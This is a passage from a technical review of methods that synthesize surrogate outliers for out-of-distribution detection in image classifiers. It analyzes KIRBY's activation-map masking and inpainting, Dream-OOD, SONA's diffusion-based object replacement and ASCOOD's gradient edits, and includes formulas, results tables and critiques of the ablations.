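Here $z_{jc}$ is the strength of feature $c$ at position $j$, and $w_{kc}$ is that feature's weight for class $k$. The grid is much coarser than the image, so the last step enlarges the map to the image's size.

Later variants replace the weights with gradients, $g_{jc} = \partial f_k / \partial z_{jc}$, which measure how much the logit would change if a feature became slightly stronger. This lets researchers compute maps at earlier layers too. Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over all positions. Layer-CAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, keeps a separate gradient for each position and sets negative gradients to zero:

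$$L_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \max(0,\, g_{jc})\, z_{jc}\Big)$$

KIRBY applies Layer-CAM to the last layer before GAP. If only GAP and the linear layer follow, the gradient is $w_{kc}/n$ at each of the $n$ positions, so Layer-CAM gives the original map without the evidence against the class. Suppose a position has a hull feature of strength 4 with a "ship" weight of 2, and a wing feature of strength 3 with a weight of $-1$. The original map has the value $8 - 3 = 5$ there, and Layer-CAM has $8/n$. The factor $1/n$ disappears when KIRBY rescales the map.

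The region that supports a class is sometimes only part of the object. In *Learning Deep Features*, the maps for hens and for briards, a breed of sheepdog, highlighted the head, and the maps for barbells highlighted the plates. The paper tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum. Its best network labeled 65.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 43.6% had both the right label and a matching box, so the box was wrong for about a third of the correctly labeled photographs.

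KIRBY inherits this weakness. If it erases only a hen's head, the picture still shows a hen, but the rejector learns to treat it as an outlier.

### From map to mask

KIRBY rescales the map to values $A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and erases every pixel whose value reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_{ij} \geq \lambda \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{x} = x \odot M$$

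The symbol $\odot$ means that KIRBY multiplies each image pixel by the matching mask entry. Kim and colleagues set the threshold $\lambda$ to 0.3, and a higher value would erase less of the image.

Take an invented 4-by-4 map of a ship at sea and its mask at $\lambda = 0.3$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.0 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 1.0 & 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

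KIRBY erases 6 of the 16 positions. If the 0.2 at the left of the third row is the ship's stern, the 0.3 at the right is its bow, and the 0.4 in the bottom row is foam, the mask removes the bow and the foam but leaves the stern. A threshold of 0.2 would also remove the stern and another piece of water. A threshold of 0.5 would erase only the four central positions and leave both ends of the ship.

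The foam is an example of a more basic problem, which is that KIRBY erases whatever supports the class, including some of the scenery if the classifier relies on it. In the earlier ship example, each ship position contributed 10 to the "ship" logit and each water position 6. Dividing by the maximum would give the water a value of 0.6, so KIRBY would erase the entire picture. Subtracting the minimum first would give the water a value of 0, so KIRBY would erase only the ship. Kim and colleagues specify only that the values lie between 0 and 1. Even with the second kind of rescaling, KIRBY tends to erase the parts of the background that mislead the classifier most, which are the parts that most need to stay in the surrogates.

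### Filling the hole from its edge

KIRBY fills the hole with an algorithm by Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*. It works inward from the edge and fills the pixels closest to the known image first. To keep this order, it calculates each missing pixel's distance $T$ from the original edge and maintains a sorted list of the pixels on the current boundary. It then repeats three steps until the list is empty:

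1. Take the boundary pixel with the smallest distance and mark it as known.
2. Fill any neighbors of that pixel that are still missing, using the known pixels around them.
3. Add those neighbors to the list.

The brightness $I(p)$ of a missing pixel $p$ is a weighted average of estimates from the known pixels $q$ within a small radius:

$$I(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,\big[I(q) + \nabla I(q)\cdot(p-q)\big]}{\sum_q w(p,q)}$$

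The gradient $\nabla I(q)$ describes how brightness changes around $q$, so the estimate continues the trend instead of copying a value. If brightness rises by 10 per pixel toward the hole and the last two known pixels are 40 and 50, the estimates from them for the next pixel are $40 + 20$ and $50 + 10$, both 60. The algorithm treats each channel of a color image separately.

The weight $w(p,q)$ is the product of three factors. The first is larger for pixels that lie straight across the boundary from $p$. The second, $1/\lVert p-q\rVert^2$, is larger for pixels near $p$. The third, $1/(1+|T(p)-T(q)|)$, is larger for pixels whose distance from the original edge is similar to that of $p$. Suppose $p$ is the first missing pixel, with $T = 1$, and two known pixels lie straight across from it at distances of 1 and 2, with $T = 0$ and $T = -1$. Their weights are $1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}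 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the nearer pixel counts six times as much. If their estimates are 60 and 80, the weighted average is about 63.

Telea developed the algorithm for small damaged areas such as scratches, stains and lettering, and reports visible blurring in regions thicker than 10 to 15 pixels. KIRBY's holes can easily be thicker than that. A square hole that covers a quarter of the picture is 16 pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and 48 pixels wide in STL-10. When KIRBY erases a large ship, the algorithm extends the sky down and the water up, and the two probably meet in a smooth smear, which the rejector could use as a cue.

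### Cropping and training the rejector

Kim and colleagues try to prevent this with a second kind of surrogate. During training, they replace each inpainted image, with probability 0.5, by its patch farthest from the filled area. They find this patch with a sliding window a quarter the size of the image, then enlarge the patch to full size.

The patch usually contains no filled pixels, but it lacks fine detail once enlarged, and the rejector could use this as a cue too. A CIFAR patch is 8 or 16 pixels wide before it is enlarged to 32, depending on whether "a quarter" refers to width or area.

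The rejector is a small network with two fully connected layers and 2,048 hidden units. It takes the frozen classifier's last features as input. Kim and colleagues train it for only five epochs (passes through the data) with cross-entropy loss, using equal numbers of surrogates and training images. They test two versions. KIRBY-B has a binary output, while KIRBY-M adds a reject class to the known classes.

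The classifier stays frozen, so every image the rejector accepts gets the same label as before, but the rejector can only use information that the classifier's features still contain.

### Choosing the map and the layer

Kim and colleagues compared four types of map with KIRBY-M. For the three CAM variants, they also varied which of the network's three blocks of layers supplied the map. FPR95 in percent, averaged over three training sets and six outlier sets, was:

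| Map | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 (last) | Published localization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 35.8 | 35.2 | 30.9 | 54.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 38.6 | 37.8 | 31.0 | 56.4 |
| Layer-CAM | 38.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 57.8 |

The layer matters far more than the type of map. Moving from the first block to the last lowered FPR95 by 5 to 8 points, while the three types of map differed by 0.2 points in the last block. Kim and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, so maps from those layers miss much of the object. A map's accuracy at locating objects did not predict how well it worked in KIRBY.

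The near-tie in the last block is unsurprising, because Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM use almost the same formula there. Maps from the last layer locate objects only roughly, so Jiang and colleagues designed Layer-CAM to give reliable maps at other layers too, but KIRBY does not use that advantage.

SmoothGrad, the fourth type, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image and scores individual pixels. Its FPR95 on STL-10 was 72.0%, compared with 44.8% for Layer-CAM in the last block. On CIFAR-10 it was 15.3%, close to Layer-CAM's 14.0%. SmoothGrad maps tend to be speckled, so they probably do not erase whole objects cleanly, but this apparently matters little on CIFAR-10.

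### Choosing the fill

The next comparison kept the Layer-CAM mask and changed what went into the hole. Conditional sampling, the most elaborate method, generates a random texture that fits the surrounding pixels. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, for KIRBY-M in percent:

| Fill | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 95.3 / 23.0 | 88.8 / 41.2 | 84.3 / 55.1 |
| Mean color | 96.6 / 15.8 | 92.1 / 34.1 | 87.3 / 50.6 |
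| Conditional sampling | 97.4 / 11.4 | 92.3 / 29.6 | 84.6 / 51.4 |
| Fast marching | 97.0 / 14.0 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 89.5 / 44.8 |

The comparison between black holes and fast marching seems unfair. The figures for black holes, which are much worse, are identical to those Kim and colleagues report elsewhere for surrogates without cropping, while the fast-marching figures match those with cropping.

Filling the hole with a flat mean color came within half an AUROC point of fast marching on both CIFAR sets. A flat patch does not look like water or grass, so a realistic background cannot explain most of KIRBY's success on these datasets. A realistic background may matter more on STL-10, where fast marching beat the flat fill by about two points.

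Conditional sampling had the lowest FPR95 on both CIFAR sets, but Kim and colleagues chose fast marching because it is 60 to 180 times faster. It takes about 2 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 125 for conditional sampling. Processing all 50,000 training images would take two minutes with fast marching and an hour and three quarters with conditional sampling, which is still a modest amount of time for a one-time step. Speed becomes decisive for larger collections. At the rates measured on STL-10, 1.2 million images would take about 3 hours with fast marching and 22 days with conditional sampling on the same processor.

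Kim and colleagues call the threshold $\lambda$ the only key parameter that needs tuning. They found that its effect depended mostly on the training set and hardly on the outlier set, which helps because developers always have the training set. However, they measured this effect and compared the maps and fills on the same six outlier sets they used for the final results. This probably favors KIRBY slightly, although several competing methods also had settings tuned on outliers.

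### What the ablation says about the explanation

An ablation adds or removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes. Kim and colleagues started with a randomly placed mask that erased 25% to 50% of each picture and left the hole unfilled. They then switched to the CAM-guided mask, added inpainting and finally added cropping. AUROC for KIRBY-M, in percent, was:

| Surrogates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
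|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask, unfilled | 95.16 | 88.10 | 83.35 |
| CAM mask, unfilled | 95.30 | 88.81 | 84.28 |
| CAM mask, inpainted | 96.33 | 90.07 | 87.76 |
| CAM mask, inpainted, with cropping | 97.03 | 92.31 | 89.50 |

Aiming the mask at the object added only 0.14 to 0.93 points. Inpainting added 1.0 to 3.5 points, and cropping added 0.7 to 2.2. Kim and colleagues averaged five runs but do not report how much the runs varied, so the 0.14-point gain may be noise.

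Random masks worked almost as well, which casts some doubt on the idea behind KIRBY that surrogates work because they keep the background and lose the class features. A random mask often leaves much of the object visible. In the invented map above, a square mask covering a quarter of the picture can be placed in nine ways. Every placement hides at least one of the four most active positions, but only one hides all four. Most of these surrogates would still show a large part of a ship and teach the rejector to reject it.

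Random black holes also account for most of KIRBY-M's improvement over the classifier's own confidence, which had an average AUROC of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 75.0% on CIFAR-100 and 74.4% on STL-10. They produced about two thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10, three quarters on CIFAR-100 and three fifths on STL-10. A rejector trained on pictures with random black holes beat the Mahalanobis score on all three datasets.

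One possible reason is that any damaged photograph makes a useful surrogate outlier. The damage moves the classifier's features away from those of intact training images, perhaps in directions that many real outliers share.

Another interpretation is more favorable to KIRBY. A black hole is such an obvious cue that the rejector may ignore everything else, so what the hole covered would make little difference. Removing the object might help only once inpainting has hidden the hole. Kim and colleagues did not test a random mask with inpainting and cropping, which would distinguish between the two interpretations. If that version also reached 97% on CIFAR-10, the activation map would be unnecessary there.

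The gain from inpainting also doesn't show whether the backgrounds matter, because inpainting both makes the surrogates look more like real backgrounds and makes the editing harder to detect. The second effect would help even if the backgrounds did not matter.

### Distances in feature space

Kim and colleagues explain the gains by closeness, arguing that each step makes the surrogates more similar to the training images and therefore more useful. As a measure, they use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets in the classifier's feature space. It is the largest distance from any image in one set to its nearest neighbor in the other:

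$$d_H = \max\Big(\max_{x \in \text{ID}}\ \min_{s \in \text{sur}} d(x,s),\ \ \max_{s \in \text{sur}}\ \min_{x \in \text{ID}} d(x,s)\Big)$$

For comparison, they include outliers from an earlier method, which trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce images near the edge of the training data.

| Surrogates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN images | 86.5 | 203.4 | 408.8 |
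| CAM mask, unfilled | 74.5 | 182.3 | 395.2 |
| CAM mask, inpainted | 64.2 | 179.5 | 345.1 |
| CAM mask, inpainted, with cropping | 55.0 | 175.9 | 282.2 |

The distance falls at every step while AUROC rises, but this does not prove that closeness causes the improvement. Inpainting also hides the hole and cropping adds variety, and either change could improve detection on its own.

The drops in distance do not match the gains in AUROC well. On CIFAR-100, cropping reduced the distance by only 2% but raised AUROC by 2.2 points, while on CIFAR-10 it reduced the distance by 14% and raised AUROC by 0.7 points. The Hausdorff distance is also sensitive to extreme cases. If one surrogate lies 55 away from its nearest training image and all the others lie within 1 of theirs, the Hausdorff distance is 55.

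Closeness to the training images cannot be sufficient, because exact copies would have a distance of zero and teach a rejector nothing. A better test would compare surrogates that are equally close to the training images but differ in whether they contain the object.

### Detection results

Kim and colleagues tested KIRBY on six outlier sets against confidence, the Mahalanobis score and several other methods, including outlier exposure. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then the average FPR95, in percent, for a WideResNet classifier:

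| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 91.4 / 48.9 | 75.0 / 79.8 | 74.4 / 82.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.9 / 30.4 | 86.1 / 46.1 | 80.2 / 62.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.3 / 8.3 | 84.6 / 58.7 | not tested |
| KIRBY-M | 97.0 / 14.0 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 89.5 / 44.8 |
| KIRBY-B | 97.8 / 9.4 | 93.1 / 26.7 | 88.8 / 41.5 |

KIRBY-B almost matched outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and far outperformed it on CIFAR-100, although outlier exposure used a much larger collection of real photographs. It also avoids the small accuracy loss that Kim and colleagues cite for outlier exposure, from 75.96% to 75.62% on CIFAR-100. They did not test outlier exposure on STL-10 because the outlier collection contains only 32-by-32 images.

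The lead on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a weak outlier-exposure baseline. Bitterwolf and colleagues' outlier-exposure classifier for CIFAR-100 had an average FPR95 of 35.0%, well below the 58.7% for outlier exposure here. They used other surrogates and a different mix of test outliers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that outlier exposure can do much better on CIFAR-100 than it did in this test.

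KIRBY's advantage held when Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with a ResNet and a DenseNet. Across the nine combinations of network and training set, KIRBY-B had the highest average AUROC in four and KIRBY-M in the other five. These tests compared KIRBY with confidence and five other scores that leave the classifier unchanged, but not with outlier exposure.

### Uneven results on similar outliers

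The averages hide large differences between outlier sets. FPR95 in percent was:

| Training set and method | SVHN | Textures | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, shrunken | iSUN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, KIRBY-B | 4.7 | 15.8 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 85.6 | 79.9 | 23.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 28.4 | 40.1 | 76.5 | 20.6 | 25.1 | 85.8 |
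| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 61.8 | 62.0 | 14.6 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100, KIRBY-B | 15.0 | 32.4 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 72.7 |
| STL-10, energy | 89.6 | 87.7 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| STL-10, Mahalanobis | 5.1 | 32.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| STL-10, KIRBY-B | 1.0 | 76.3 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 44.3 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, KIRBY-B accepted 72.7% of Places365 images but only 14.6% of shrunken LSUN images and 13.0% of iSUN images. All three collections consist of scenes and were about equally difficult for the energy score and outlier exposure, so their content alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

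The way researchers prepared the images may better explain the gap. Shrinking can leave unnatural pixel patterns, like those that led Zhang and colleagues to drop the shrunken version of LSUN. KIRBY's rejector could be especially sensitive to these patterns because it was trained on smeared and enlarged surrogates. The Mahalanobis score has a similar gap without using surrogates, which suggests that the classifier's features already reflect the patterns.

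The STL-10 results fit this explanation. For that test, Kim and colleagues made new LSUN images from the original photographs at 96 by 96 pixels, a size that required less shrinking. The gap disappeared: KIRBY-B accepted 43.6% of the shrunken LSUN images and 44.3% of the Places365 images. The classifier and the resolution also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the artifacts.

Another hint is that KIRBY-B accepted only 1.0% of the house-number images from SVHN. These images are only 32 pixels wide, so matching them to STL-10 meant enlarging them threefold, much as KIRBY enlarges its cropped patches.

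In the same experiment, KIRBY-B accepted 76.3% of the Textures images, more than twice as many as the Mahalanobis score did. Close-up patterns such as stripes or bubbles rarely contain any of STL-10's animals or vehicles, so a rejector that checked for those objects should have rejected nearly all of them. One that rejected images for having smooth or blurred areas would accept many of them, because patterns often have fine detail.

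Artifacts do not account for all of KIRBY's advantage on CIFAR-100. Without iSUN and the shrunken LSUN, its average FPR95 is 33%, compared with 52% for outlier exposure, and its lead falls from 32 to 18 points. The exception is Places365, which probably has the most natural scenery of the six sets. Outlier exposure accepted fewer of its images than KIRBY-B did with both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Images with little background

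Kim and colleagues found that KIRBY worked well on Fashion-MNIST, even though its garments lie on plain black, which leaves little background to keep. With handwritten digits, Japanese characters and letters from many alphabets as outliers, the average FPR95 was 0.12% for KIRBY-M and 2.63% for KIRBY-B.

However, the test was easy. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.72%, and DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the last layer, reached 0.37%, both better than KIRBY-B. The experiment also does not address the harder case, in which a cat's face fills the whole frame. Inpainting can easily extend a black surround into a hole, but it has nothing suitable to extend when the image has no visible background.

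KIRBY's success on Fashion-MNIST is also weak support for the shared-background explanation, because the black background there doesn't indicate any particular class. KIRBY evidently works on that dataset for some other reason.

### The missing test on shared backgrounds

Kim and colleagues motivated KIRBY with CIFAR-100 images that a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabeled, such as sea and mountains, but they did not use those images as test outliers. Their six main test sets consist mostly of conventional outliers, such as house numbers, close-up patterns and indoor scenes. Some Places365 landscapes share scenery with the known classes, but the results average them with the dataset's other images.

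A simple, direct test would be to have a CIFAR-10 rejector score CIFAR-100's sea, plain and mountain images separately from images of objects in unfamiliar settings. Waterbirds would allow a stricter version. Unedited scenes from either source would also test whether the rejector can detect that an object is missing without relying on a smear.

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026), a later paper, could have filled this gap. It compares a new method with more than 30 others, using Waterbirds and CelebA to test outliers that share a misleading cue with the training images. However, the comparison leaves out KIRBY, which Regmi describes as similar in motivation and goal.

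## Replacing the object with gradients or diffusion models

KIRBY fills the object's area with a smooth patch, so its surrogates rarely show a different object in a familiar setting, such as a cow on a lawn. Two later methods change the object instead of erasing it. SONA (Semantic Outlier generation via Nuisance Awareness) uses an image generator to turn the object into one of another class. ASCOOD (Approach to Spurious, fine-grained and Conventional OOD Detection) distorts the object's most influential pixels in a way that makes the classifier more confident.

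### Outliers generated from nothing

SONA relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the random noise that developers add to photographs in small steps. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and gradually remove it to make a picture, guided by a caption.

Dream-OOD, an earlier method by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, uses such a generator without editing any photograph. It works in three steps:

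1. Train an image network so that the features of each training photograph lie close to the generator's numerical code for its class name.
2. Pick photographs whose features lie far from their neighbors, add random noise to those features, and keep the candidates farthest from the training data.
3. Give the result to the generator in place of the class name, and let it draw a picture from pure noise.

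Dream-OOD avoids the need to describe unknown outliers in words. With 100 ImageNet classes and 100,000 generated surrogates, it reached an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 48.1% for plain confidence. Du and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of prompting the generator with the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes. This gave an AUROC of 87.8%, below both Dream-OOD (92.0%) and plain confidence (90.0%), so realistic pictures of other things are not always useful surrogates.

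Nothing in Dream-OOD ties a generated picture to the scenery of a particular photograph. The generator invents the background along with everything else.

### How SONA edits a photograph

*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) starts from a training photograph instead. The method encodes the photograph in the generator's compressed form, adds noise up to a randomly chosen step between 1 and 50, and then removes the noise under new instructions. Some of the original picture remains because the noise never erases it completely.

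The stopping point alone gives poor control. With too little noise the picture barely changes, and with too much the scenery disappears along with the object. SONA therefore treats different regions differently, and it finds them by comparing two noise estimates. Let $z_t$ be the encoded picture at noise step $t$, and let $c$ be a caption such as "barn". The effect of the caption is

$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

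where $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ is the generator's noise estimate with the caption and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is its estimate without one. Where the word "barn" makes a large difference, the picture probably shows a barn. SONA marks the positions with the largest absolute values as the semantic region $M_S$ and those with the smallest as the nuisance region $M_N$. (Yoon and colleagues describe each region as the top or bottom 1% to 5% of values, but their experiments use a threshold of 0.2, which suggests 20%.)

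At every step, SONA adds three terms to the noise estimate. Here $c_{\text{ID}}$ is the photograph's own class, $c_{\text{OOD}}$ is a class the classifier does not know, and $\odot$ is multiplication position by position:

$$\Delta_{\text{ID}} = -M_S(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{N}} = M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}}) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{OOD}} = M_S(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}}) \odot \big(1 - M_N(z_t, c_{\text{ID}})\big) \odot \psi(z_t, c_{\text{OOD}})$$

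$\Delta_{\text{ID}}$ pushes the object away from its old class, $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ holds the nuisance region close to the original, and $\Delta_{\text{OOD}}$ draws in the new class. The complete estimate is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,(\Delta_{\text{ID}} + \Delta_{\text{N}} + \Delta_{\text{OOD}})$$

with a strength $s$ of 10.

One of the paper's illustrations turns a barn into an airliner. Suppose the picture had only five positions and each mask covered two of them. With invented values for the caption effects:

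| Position | Effect of "barn" | Effect of "airliner" | What SONA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn door | 3.0 | 2.0 | Removes "barn", adds "airliner" |
| Barn wall | 2.0 | 1.0 | Removes "barn" |
| Fence | 1.0 | 0.5 | Adds no guidance |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.3 | Preserves |
| Sky | 0.2 | 2.5 | Preserves |

Without the factor $1 - M_N$ in $\Delta_{\text{OOD}}$, SONA would redraw the sky as well as the barn. Airliners belong in the sky, so the new caption has its largest effect there.

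KIRBY's activation map marks whatever the classifier relies on, including water that misleads it. SONA's regions do not depend on the classifier, so they are less likely to include scenery merely because it misleads the classifier. But the generator also learned "ship" from photographs, so it probably associates ships with water too, and the word may well change its estimate for the water around the hull.

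### Training on the edited pictures

The classifier trains on each photograph $x$ together with its edited copy $\tilde x$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \gamma\, L_{\text{OE}}(\tilde x) + I\big(r(x);\, r(\tilde x)\big)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $L_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier exposure loss, which asks for equal class probabilities. (The printed formula for $L_{\text{OE}}$ lacks a logarithm, presumably by mistake, since without it the term would be constant.) The last term is the mutual information between the features of the two pictures:

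$$I\big(r(x); r(\tilde x)\big) = \text{KL}\Big(P\big(r(x), r(\tilde x)\big)\,\Big\|\,P\big(r(x)\big)\,P\big(r(\tilde x)\big)\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The mutual information is zero if the features of one picture give no information about those of the other. A photograph and its edited copy share scenery but not an object, so their features are related mainly through the scenery. Minimizing this term should therefore keep the network from representing the scenery, while the cross-entropy loss preserves the features needed to tell the classes apart. Yoon and colleagues cannot compute the term exactly, so they minimize an estimated upper bound.

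Most of the benefit comes from the surrogates. On ImageNet-200, using energy as the rejection score, near-outlier AUROC was 82.5% with cross-entropy alone, 87.2% with the outlier exposure loss added, and 88.4% with all three terms.

### SONA's results and the role of the preserved region

The near outliers in this test come from SSB-hard, with 980 classes that resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO, with 64. AUROC and accuracy on known classes, in percent, were:

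| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 | 85.8 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 | 86.6 |

Dream-OOD outperformed both scores on far outliers but did worse than both on near ones. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to surrogates that differ from the training images in both object and setting.

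Outlier exposure is a more informative comparison because both methods used the same 800 ImageNet classes outside the training set. Outlier exposure trained on real photographs of those classes, while SONA used only their names, as captions. SONA still led by 3.5 points, or 2.4 without its mutual-information term. Its advantage therefore does not come from a better choice of unknown classes.

The ablation gives the clearest evidence that preserving the setting matters. Generator, captions, classifier and loss all stayed the same, and only the guidance changed:

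| Guidance | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance over the whole picture | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Remove the old class | 83.7 | 93.4 |
| Also add the new class, even in the nuisance region | 82.6 | 93.9 |
| Also add the new class, but outside the nuisance region | 84.6 | 94.2 |
| Same as above, and preserve the nuisance region | 88.4 | 95.9 |

Preserving the nuisance region raised near-outlier AUROC from 84.6% to 88.4%, a larger gain than the other two terms combined. Letting the new class extend into that region lowered AUROC by 2 points. KIRBY's ablation could not separate the effect of a realistic background from that of a well-hidden hole, but here the same generator produces every version, so differences in editing artifacts should be much smaller.

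The size of the gain is still puzzling. $M_N$ selects the positions where the caption makes the least difference, so $\Delta_{\text{N}}$ is small by construction. Small changes can accumulate over many steps at a strength of 10, but Yoon and colleagues do not measure how much more of the background is preserved.

Preserving the background is also not enough. Yoon and colleagues tested four existing diffusion methods for image editing, which are designed to change one thing in a picture and leave the rest alone. Surrogates made with these methods gave near-outlier AUROCs of 82.7% to 84.1%, hardly better than using no surrogates. They explain that some of the edits remain almost identical to the original, while others move too far from it. SONA's random stopping point produces a range of pictures in between. When Yoon and colleagues applied the same guidance to the whole picture, results depended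 heavily on the stopping point and peaked at step 25.

SSB-hard and NINCO also contain outliers chosen for their similarity to known classes or their difficulty, rather than for their backgrounds. SONA's result on them shows that preserving backgrounds helps with similar outliers in general, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier accepts an image of an empty lake as a known class.

### What the generator contributes

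Although SONA needs no additional dataset, as Yoon and colleagues point out, it draws on one indirectly by using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned images, according to Du and colleagues. Those images almost certainly include many of the things used as test outliers. The 800 class names add further information, since the outliers in SSB-hard and NINCO resemble ImageNet classes.

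The class names matter little. Replacing them with captions from LAION, a huge web collection of images and text, lowered far-outlier AUROC from 95.9% to 94.7% and near-outlier AUROC from 88.4% to 87.3%. The lower near-outlier score is still above that of outlier exposure with real photographs. For the full ImageNet, where no classes are left over to serve as captions, Yoon and colleagues used LAION throughout and reached 85.3% on near outliers, against 82.7% for outlier exposure and 76.0% for confidence. However, LAION also supplied the generator's training data, so this test still depends on what the generator learned from that data, even though it removes the class list.

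The generator may leave traces too. Every SONA surrogate, including its preserved parts, passes through the generator's encoder and decoder, while the training photographs do not. A classifier could learn to spot slight changes in texture from this process. The good results on real outliers suggest that it learns more than that, but the paper's ablations do not include the obvious control, which is to encode and decode the training photographs without editing them.

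Some surrogates may still show the original class. Yoon and colleagues say that they do not aim for perfect replacement and that natural-looking corruption is enough. To test how hard SONA pictures are to detect, they used them as outliers for existing methods. Using the classifier's confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 66.3%, compared with 80.4% on SSB-hard, and outlier exposure reached only 71.6% on the SONA pictures. A new object in a familiar scene is evidently hard to detect, but any failed edits would also lower these scores, because a rejector should accept a picture that still shows the original class.

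Separating the object from the background doesn't work for classes that are themselves scenery. ImageNet includes lakesides, cliffs and icebergs, which Yoon and colleagues list among their difficult cases. Removing "lakeside" from a picture means removing the water and shore, which would be the background in a picture of a duck.

SONA also does not solve the opposite problem, which is to accept known objects under unfamiliar conditions. When Yoon and colleagues counted blurred, drawn and otherwise altered pictures of known classes as ID images, SONA's near-outlier AUROC fell to 58.2%, which was the best result in the comparison but not far above chance.

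### Adding the classifier's own gradient

ASCOOD, by Regmi, needs no generator. It asks which pixels would raise the score of the correct class and changes those pixels. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the correct logit is

$$G = \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

and the surrogate is

$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{top}}$$

where $G_{\text{top}}$ keeps the largest entries of $G$ by absolute value, usually 5% or 10% of them, and sets the rest to zero. The number $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. Since the gradient tends to be larger on the object than on the scenery, the edit mostly affects the object.

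The classifier creates these surrogates while it is still learning, so the early ones are unreliable. For Waterbirds, Regmi starts with an $\alpha$ of 300 and lowers it steadily to 30. The high starting value makes large changes even where the gradient points to the wrong places. The later, smaller changes leave surrogates that are harder to tell from real birds.

Training combines the cross-entropy loss with a penalty for any departure from equal class probabilities on the surrogates. It also standardizes the features before the last layer:

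$$\tilde r = \sigma\,\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}, \qquad \lVert \tilde r \rVert = \sigma\sqrt{m-1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are taken over the features of a single image. With 512 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, every image's feature vector has a Euclidean length of about 11.3. A network can normally become more confident by making its features larger, which raises all the differences between logits. Standardization prevents this, so the feature vectors of surrogates and ID images must differ in direction.

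The method's performance depends strongly on $\sigma$. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an FPR95 on Waterbirds of 11.4% with $\sigma = 0.5$, 34.0% with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 51.8% with $\sigma = 2.5$, where the runs varied widely.

### Why adding works better than subtracting

Adding and subtracting the gradient change every pixel by the same amount, so they should damage the object about equally. They have opposite effects on the classifier. For small changes,

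$$f_y(x \pm \alpha G) \approx f_y(x) \pm \alpha \lVert G \rVert^2$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the nine others have logits of 0, which gives a confidence of 94%. An addition that raises the correct logit by 4 increases confidence to 99.9%, and a subtraction that lowers it by 4 reduces confidence to 23%. Outlier exposure pushes this logit down in proportion to the class's probability minus 0.1, which is 0.90 for the surrogate made by addition and 0.13 for the one made by subtraction. The classifier learns little from the subtracted version because its confidence there is already low.

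Regmi tested this on fine-grained tasks, in which the outliers are car models or aircraft variants that were left out of training. FPR95, then AUROC, in percent, were:

| Surrogates | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential pixels shuffled | 63.8 / 85.4 | 48.0 / 83.9 |
| Gradient subtracted | 60.2 / 86.3 | 50.2 / 83.6 |
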